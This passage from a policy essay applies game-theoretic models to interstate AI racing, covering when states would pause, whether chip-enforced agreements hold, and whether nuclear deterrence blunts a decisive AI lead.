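It will pause even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ [*sW* / (1 − *s*)] (e<sup>*B*</sup> − 1) *q* − 1

*C* is the harm from losing control, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all). The chance that a racing winner stays in control is *s*, or 0.85, and *q* is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. *B* is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ is uncertainty about the technology. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give:

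| Assumptions | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, low uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. A government that thinks losing control could mean human extinction would presumably put *C* well above 1.6, so under the model a moratorium can be in a state's own interest.

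If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, the laggard needs a *C* of at least 3.1 to join a mutual pause, while the leader will join at almost any *C* above zero because pausing together protects its lead. The leader's offer to pause is therefore weak evidence of good intentions.

A pause in this model also ends with one state winning. If the winner takes all, the loser is as much at the winner's mercy as it would be after a race that ended safely. The model explains how states might avoid losing control of AI, but the leader still has the same problem of proving its restraint.

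Aarne and Petrie ask when a state would stick to an agreement enforced by chips. They give mutual compliance a value of 1 and count both losing the race and a catastrophe as 0. Cheating doesn't pay if

*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1

Here *U* is the value of winning, *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* is the chance that the first to cheat wins. They suggest that *U* is at most 1.5 and *d* at least 0.1. With those values, the agreement holds if *w* is below 74 percent, which seems achievable if the chips expose cheating quickly.

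A *U* of 1.5 may describe a security-seeking state, but a greedy state values winning more. If *U* is 3, cheating pays whenever *w* is above 37 percent, and even a cheater caught immediately would have about a 50 percent chance of winning. A greedy state would therefore sign and then cheat, unless it thought a race was at least 33 percent likely to end in catastrophe. The model shows that two fairly contented states could keep such an agreement, but not that they could infer from each other's signatures that both were contented.

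Some modelers are more pessimistic. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race with nuclear deterrence. Suppose a nuclear first strike has an even chance of success, and launching it means a loss of 2 whatever the outcome. If failure would mean a further loss of 100, the prize must be worth at least 104 to justify the attack. If the further loss would be 200, the prize must be worth at least 204. Fear of disaster therefore encourages states to wait. In an AI race, however, waiting does not make a state safer, because its rival may cause the disaster anyway. This is a good argument against pausing alone, but a verified joint pause would also remove the danger from the rival.

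### Whether the lead would be decisive

All of this matters much less if AI can't give one state a decisive advantage, and Fearon argues in the Perry World House volume that it can't. A state that can still destroy a few of its attacker's cities is too dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. It has many ways to keep that ability, such as hiding its missiles better or smuggling bombs into the attacker's cities in advance.

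A simple calculation supports Fearon's position. Suppose a country launches 300 warheads in retaliation and the leading state's defenses stop 99 percent of them. The remaining three warheads could still hit three cities. The defenses would have to be 99.8 percent reliable against each warhead to have even a 50 percent chance of stopping all 300, and no leading state could fully test such a system before relying on it.

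Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that brilliant strategy or fast decisions probably would not win wars outright. But Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* takes seriously the possibility that superintelligence might produce a weapon able to disable an enemy's command systems and overwhelm its forces. Rendall and colleagues add that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. That is a fair warning about the distant future, but it gives a government little reason to start a nuclear war now.

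LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes that nuclear deterrence matters more than the AI race, because the winner will not rule the world as long as deterrence survives, and the danger is grave whoever wins if it fails.

Rivals may still attack out of fear, even if the fear is mistaken. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they would. Officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a project, and bombing a nuclear power's data centers would be extremely dangerous. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a visible surge in one side's AI capabilities could frighten the other into taking a similar risk. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war.

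They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least in public, or that the United States is doing so consistently. Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A leading state bent on domination would lose more from such sales than one that mainly wanted the revenue, so the sales are mild evidence of restraint, though probably unintended.

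*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient. A rival would then gain less by attacking data centers, whether or not it believed American promises. But the rival would still have reason to fear what the surviving data centers might produce.
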